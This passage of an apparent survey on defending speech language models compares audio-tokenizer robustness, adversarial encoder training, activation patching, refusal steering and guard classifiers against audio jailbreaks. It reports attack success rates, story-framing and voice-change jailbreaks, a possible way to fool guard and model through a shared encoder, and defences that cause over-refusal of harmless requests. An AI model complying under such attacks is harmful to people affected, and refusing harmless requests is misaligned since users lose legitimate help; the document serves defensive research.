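Each p_i contains 13 numbers. The branch keeps only their signs, which gives 13 bits. For each bit, the tokenizer takes the value that most branches produced. It then reads the 13 bits as a number from 0 to 8,191, which is the token.

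Voting on bits can recover a token even when most branches get it wrong. In an example from the paper, the clean recording gives token 3485, but noise makes three of the five branches produce other tokens. The branches differ on only two of the 13 bits, the ones worth 128 and 32.

| Branch | Token | Bit worth 128 | Bit worth 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3485 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3517 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3517 | 1 | 1 |
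| 4 | 3485 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3357 | 0 | 0 |
| Result of the vote | 3485 | 1 (4 to 1) | 0 (3 to 2) |

A vote on whole tokens would have tied between 3485 and 3517.

During training, one or two of the five branches receive the vector from a noisy copy of the recording, and the others receive the vector from the clean recording. A consensus loss penalises each branch's squared distance from the average of all five, so the branches with noisy input learn to match the rest.

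Across six kinds of noise, 10.2% of StableToken's tokens changed, compared with 26.2% for S3Tokenizer, the most stable of the other transcription-trained tokenizers tested. The researchers also removed parts of the design one after another. The averages over the six kinds of noise are:

| Version | Tokens changed |
|---|---|
| Full design | 10.2% |
| Without the consensus loss | 18.4% |
| Also without noisy copies in training | 22.5% |
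| Also with one branch instead of five | 25.4% |

The parallel branches alone account for only 3 of the 15 points gained. Most of the improvement comes from training, especially the consensus loss, although that loss needs several branches to work.

A language model also performed better with more stable tokens. With a Qwen2.5-3B backbone, the word error rate on real recordings from noisy places was 35.9% with StableToken and 51.1% with GLM-4-Voice's tokenizer. Emotion recognition also declined more slowly with StableToken as noise increased, so its stability did not come from discarding tone of voice.

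Voting works best when the branches make different mistakes. Ordinary noise may push h across a few boundaries and flip scattered bits. But a perturbation that moves h far can flip the same bit in most branches, and the vote then outputs the wrong bit. This may be why voting did not protect StableToken in the earlier comparison before and after quantization.

### Training the encoder on disturbed speech

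Zhang and colleagues aim for stable encoder vectors instead of stable tokens, because a changed token may still represent nearly the same sound. Their tokenizer, ROSETok, uses the DAC codec's design with nine codebooks.

They trained it first on 96,700 hours of English and Chinese speech with random noise added. The decoder has to rebuild the clean recording. The encoder also has to match a frozen copy of Whisper, through the loss

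1 − cos(z, w)

where z is ROSETok's vector for the noisy recording and w is Whisper's vector for the clean one. In the second stage, they fine-tuned ROSETok on 2,000 recordings altered with their own adversarial perturbation, again with the clean recordings as targets.

To see what each part contributes, the researchers trained smaller versions and tested how well a simple classifier could identify spoken commands from the encoder's vectors.

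| Training | Clean speech | Noisy speech |
|---|---|---|
| Noise and Whisper | 61.1 | 60.0 |
| Whisper only | 69.3 | 11.4 |
| Noise only | 7.1 | 5.2 |

Training with noise lowered performance on clean speech by 8 points but prevented almost all of the loss in noisy conditions. Without Whisper as a teacher, the vectors were nearly useless for this task. The choice of teacher also matters. In another test, the score was 73.9 with Whisper and 31.5 with HuBERT, although the rebuilt speech was equally good.

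The main comparison is the spoken-command test with SmolLM2-135M described earlier.

| Tokenizer | Clean | Random noise | Optimised perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| XY-Tokenizer | 92.3 | 87.8 | 23.1 |
| StableToken | 96.7 | 95.4 | 35.0 |
| ROSETok, first stage | 93.0 | 92.9 | 62.4 |
| ROSETok, both stages | 92.7 | 89.3 | 77.9 |

All the scores in this table come from continuous vectors taken before the quantizer, so they don't reflect StableToken's vote or ROSETok's quantizer. ROSETok's tokens might score better or worse than its vectors.

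The score of 62.4 after the first training stage is better evidence of how ROSETok would handle new attacks than the final score of 77.9, because only the second stage trained it on the same kind of perturbation as the test. The first stage used only random noise. But the researchers computed the test perturbation on other encoders, including Whisper's, and apparently not on ROSETok itself. StableToken's encoder started from Whisper's weights, while ROSETok has a different architecture and only learned to imitate Whisper's output. Some of the 27-point gap between the two may therefore exist because the attack transfers better to StableToken. An adaptive attack on ROSETok could lower its score considerably.

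The task also did not test refusal, since SmolLM2-135M only had to identify commands. The model is also about a fiftieth the size of a typical 7-billion-parameter backbone. Zhang and colleagues warn that ROSETok's robustness depends on its training data and on the assumed attacker, and they recommend combining it with other safeguards.

Cleaning the audio before it reached an ordinary encoder only partly worked. Two noise-removal programs lowered VibeVoice-ASR's word error rate under attack from 103.9% to 42.9% and 37.8%. A diffusion model, which adds random noise and then removes it along with some of the perturbation, lowered the rate to 21.6%. The rate for clean speech was 1.4%.

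### Evidence from image tokenizers

Image research has tested encoder training against stronger attacks. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, the researchers fine-tuned only the tokenizer's encoder and kept the codebook and the language model frozen. At each step, they searched for the perturbation δ that did the most damage to the current encoder, then trained the encoder to resist it:

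min over θ of [ max over δ of Σ_i ‖h_i^θ(x + δ) − h_i^orig(x)‖² ]

Here x is the image, h^θ is the output of the encoder being trained, and h^orig is the output of the original encoder. Because the trained encoder learns to reproduce the original's output, it can replace the original without changes to the language model.

The next table shows average accuracy on three sets of questions about images. The language model is built on Llama 2 7B. The weaker attack could change each pixel value by up to 2/255 of its range and the stronger one by up to 4/255.

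| Encoder | No attack | Weaker attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.9% | 10.0% | 6.4% |
| Trained on changes up to 4/255 | 62.5% | 45.2% | 35.2% |
| Trained on changes up to 8/255 | 59.1% | 47.1% | 39.4% |
| Trained on changes up to 16/255 | 54.6% | 45.6% | 38.6% |

These attacks targeted the whole defended model, including the new encoder. Zhang and colleagues did not attack ROSETok this way. The attacks used the identity approximation to get past the quantizer, a method that had seemed to fail against neural codecs. But the same attacks reduced the original model's accuracy to 10% or less, so the quantizer alone did not stop them.

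Retraining the encoder also prevented some harmful output. In a few examples, attackers altered images so that the original model wrote an insult or a request for money. With the retrained encoder, the model described the picture instead.

Another advantage of protecting only the encoder is that the tokenizer worked better when the researchers moved it to a different task. Training an entire image classifier against attacks gave 79.4% accuracy under attack on the original task, compared with 64.4% when they retrained only the encoder. But on the different task, the tokenizer from the fully trained classifier had 31.8% accuracy on unaltered images, compared with 58.0% for the tokenizer trained by itself and 69.2% for the original tokenizer.

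The image method should in principle work for speech. ROSETok's second stage is similar, but it uses perturbations computed in advance on other encoders, while the image method computes new ones against the encoder during training. Developers would also have to accept worse performance on clean input. For images, the drop was between 4 and 12 points.

### The same repair in two places

*SPIRIT* (Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues, 2025) compared defences in the encoder and the language model of one speech model, Qwen2-Audio. Qwen2-Audio complied with none of the 246 harmful requests in clean speech, but with 79.5% of them after an attack that used full access to its weights.

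Their main defence is activation patching, which overwrites some of a network's internal values with values from another run. They first measured how much the perturbation changed each neuron i in layer l, averaged over the L positions in the input:

ΔA_i^l = (1/L) Σ_n |A_i^l(x_n + δ_n) − A_i^l(x_n)|

They then took the neurons that changed most and replaced their values with those from a clean version of the same recording.

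Without a defence, the model did not comply with 20.5% of the altered recordings. Noise-removal software alone raised this to 99.2%, and patching reached similar levels, so the methods differ mainly in how much they reduce the model's usefulness. The table shows word error rates on clean audiobooks and scores out of 10 for answers to questions about ordinary audio.

| Defence | Word error rate | Answer quality |
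|---|---|---|
| None | 2.64% | 6.77 |
| Noise removal alone | 3.40% | 6.28 |
| Patching 10% of encoder neurons | 2.86% | 6.41 |
| Patching 5% of backbone neurons | 3.15% | 6.80 |
| Adding a constant to 0.1% of encoder neurons | 85.93% | 5.97 |

Patching the backbone preserved the quality of answers, while patching the encoder preserved the words slightly better. The defence in the last row also seemed to block most attacks, but it left the model unable to transcribe speech. Its safety score can mislead because the test searched answers for certain phrases, so a meaningless answer could count as safe.

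The patching results are also less practical than they look. In the safety test, Djanibekov and colleagues took the replacement values from the original clean recording, which a deployed system would not have. In the usefulness test, they took them from a recording processed with noise-removal software, so no version of the defence has both a safety score and a usefulness score. They also did not test an attack adapted to the patching, and the defence triples the computation needed to run the model.

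Patching moves the model towards the state that clean speech would have produced, so the model refuses only if it would have refused the clean request. Although one version acts inside the backbone, patching therefore works more like a repair to the encoder than like safety training. It can't help when a model complies with a clearly spoken harmful request.

### Steering the backbone towards refusal

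*SARSteer* describes a defence that does push the model to refuse. The researchers ran 100 harmful spoken requests through the model twice, once with the typed sentence "I cannot assist with that" added and once without it. At each layer of the backbone, the difference between the average states gives a steering vector:

v = mean(with refusal text) − mean(without refusal text)

Adding v to the model's state makes refusal more likely, but could also make the model refuse harmless requests. To reduce this risk, the researchers found the ten directions in which the states for 100 harmless requests varied most. With these directions as the columns of U, they removed the matching part of v:

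v⊥ = v − UUᵀv

For example, if v is (3, 4) and harmless requests vary only along the first axis, removing the part of v along that axis leaves v⊥ = (0, 4). The defence adds 0.1 × v⊥ to the model's states while the model answers. It needs no retraining, but it adds the same vector for every request, harmful or not.

The tests pair each harmful request with a harmless one in similar words, such as making a fake bank statement and obtaining an official one. The balanced refusal rate averages the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless requests not refused, so a model that refused everything would score 50%. The table compares SARSteer with two defensive prompts, AdaShield and FSD, that other researchers designed for image models.

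| Defence | Qwen2-Audio, harmful answers | Qwen2-Audio, balanced refusal | Kimi-Audio, harmful answers | Kimi-Audio, balanced refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6% | 70.2% | 15.6% | 61.4% |
| AdaShield | 30.0% | 69.8% | 0.0% | 52.6% |
| FSD | 12.0% | 63.2% | 19.6% | 61.2% |
| SARSteer | 10.8% | 80.0% | 10.0% | 88.8% |

The prompts reduced harmful answers in most cases, but often by making the models refuse too much. With FSD, Qwen2-Audio refused 63.6% of the harmless requests in these pairs, up from 21.6%. On a general audio benchmark, its refusals rose only from 1.2% to 2.6%, so a developer who checked only that benchmark would miss the problem. The system prompt that restored refusals after fine-tuning could also cause over-refusal that a general benchmark would miss. SARSteer changed scores for general usefulness by only 0.1 out of 10 in either model.

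The researchers took the steering vector from text because Qwen2-Audio represents speech differently. In their plots, harmful and harmless written requests overlap in the backbone's early layers and separate in the middle ones, while harmful and harmless spoken requests are separate at every layer. The researchers conclude that speech has no shared region through which steering could move a request.

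One of the two experiments behind this conclusion is weak evidence. The researchers added a vector pointing from the average harmful spoken request to the average harmless one, and harmful answers rose from 51.6% to 84.0%. Arditi and colleagues made text models refuse by adding the opposite vector, from harmless to harmful. Moving a harmful request toward the harmless average should therefore increase compliance, so this result doesn't show that directions found in speech are useless.

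The other experiment is more convincing. A vector pointing from harmful requests the model answered to those it refused should have increased refusals, but the rate of harmful answers rose to 90.8%. But Foo and Lee found that a direction fitted to speech did control refusal in Qwen2.5-Omni, so the problem may be specific to some models or to the way the vector is computed.

If harmful and harmless speech are easy to tell apart inside the backbone, a defence can also be designed to act only when it detects danger. Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026) found in *AEGIS* that during successful attacks, information about risk was still readable in the middle layers but did not lead to refusal in the later layers. They added a detector in the middle layers that switches on small safety modules in later layers. Across six models and three sets of attacks, the average rate of unsafe answers fell from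 17.9% to 0.4%, while refusals of harmless requests rose marginally.

Developers can also fine-tune the model to refuse. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025) describe one method in *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection*. It raised the over-refusal rate by only 0.88% on average, but they designed it for plainly spoken harmful questions and warn that deliberate attacks on the audio may still succeed.

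### Guards that hear the audio

Some defences act before the encoder but aim to make the backbone refuse. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025) assume in *ALMGuard* that audio models already contain "safety shortcuts", patterns that can trigger safe behaviour. Feng and colleagues explain that the method triggers these patterns by adding a computed signal to selected bands of the mel spectrogram, with little effect on the words. This defence could conflict with a robust encoder, because an encoder trained to ignore small computed changes might also ignore the protective signal.

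A guard model is a separate classifier that checks requests and blocks those that seem harmful. Feng and colleagues tested VoiceShield, a guard built on Whisper, with ten open speech models and compared it with a defensive system prompt.

| Test | No defence | VoiceShield | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, plain requests | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Harmful answers, requests framed as stories | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
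| Harmful answers, up to 20 changes of voice or language | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

VoiceShield helped with harmful requests framed as stories but barely helped when attackers could try many voices and languages, even though it takes the audio itself as input. It also nearly doubled refusals of harmless requests. The prompt was much better at preventing harmful answers, but models given the prompt refused almost half of the harmless requests.

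The guard added only 0.14 seconds per request, and it saved time when it blocked a request before the main model ran. Its use of Whisper may be a weakness because many speech models also use Whisper's encoder, so a perturbation that disturbs this encoder could mislead both the guard and the model. Feng and colleagues did not test such perturbations. Misleading both at once would probably be harder if the guard used an unrelated encoder, although some perturbations transfer between encoders.

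### Matching the defence to the failure

The best place for a defence depends on what went wrong.

| Failure | What an encoder defence can do | What a backbone defence can do |
|---|---|---|
| A perturbation changes the words the model hears | Restore the words | Ask the speaker to repeat the request |
| A perturbation makes the model comply with a harmful request | Remove its effect, so that the model's usual refusal returns | Refuse, if the harm is still detectable |
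| The model complies with a clearly spoken harmful request | Nothing | Refuse |
| The voice or background changes the right answer | Preserve the cue | Learn to use the cue, if it arrives |

Developers have a real choice between defending the encoder and defending the language model only for the second failure. In that case, repairing the encoder need not make the model refuse more harmless requests, while a defence in the language model can also work against attacks that rely on wording. Using both makes sense, because a guard or steering vector can't detect a harmful request that the encoder has turned into a harmless one.

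Stronger steering towards refusal isn't enough for the child asking about tablets, because the child and an adult need different answers and steering in a single direction can't produce both. Training the backbone on paired children's and adults' voices came much closer to producing both.

Encoder defences can also remove the cues that such training depends on. StableToken's stability tests include real background sounds and count every token changed by these sounds as an error. That suits a system that only has to transcribe speech, but a tokenizer that meets this standard could leave the backbone unable to detect a smoke alarm.
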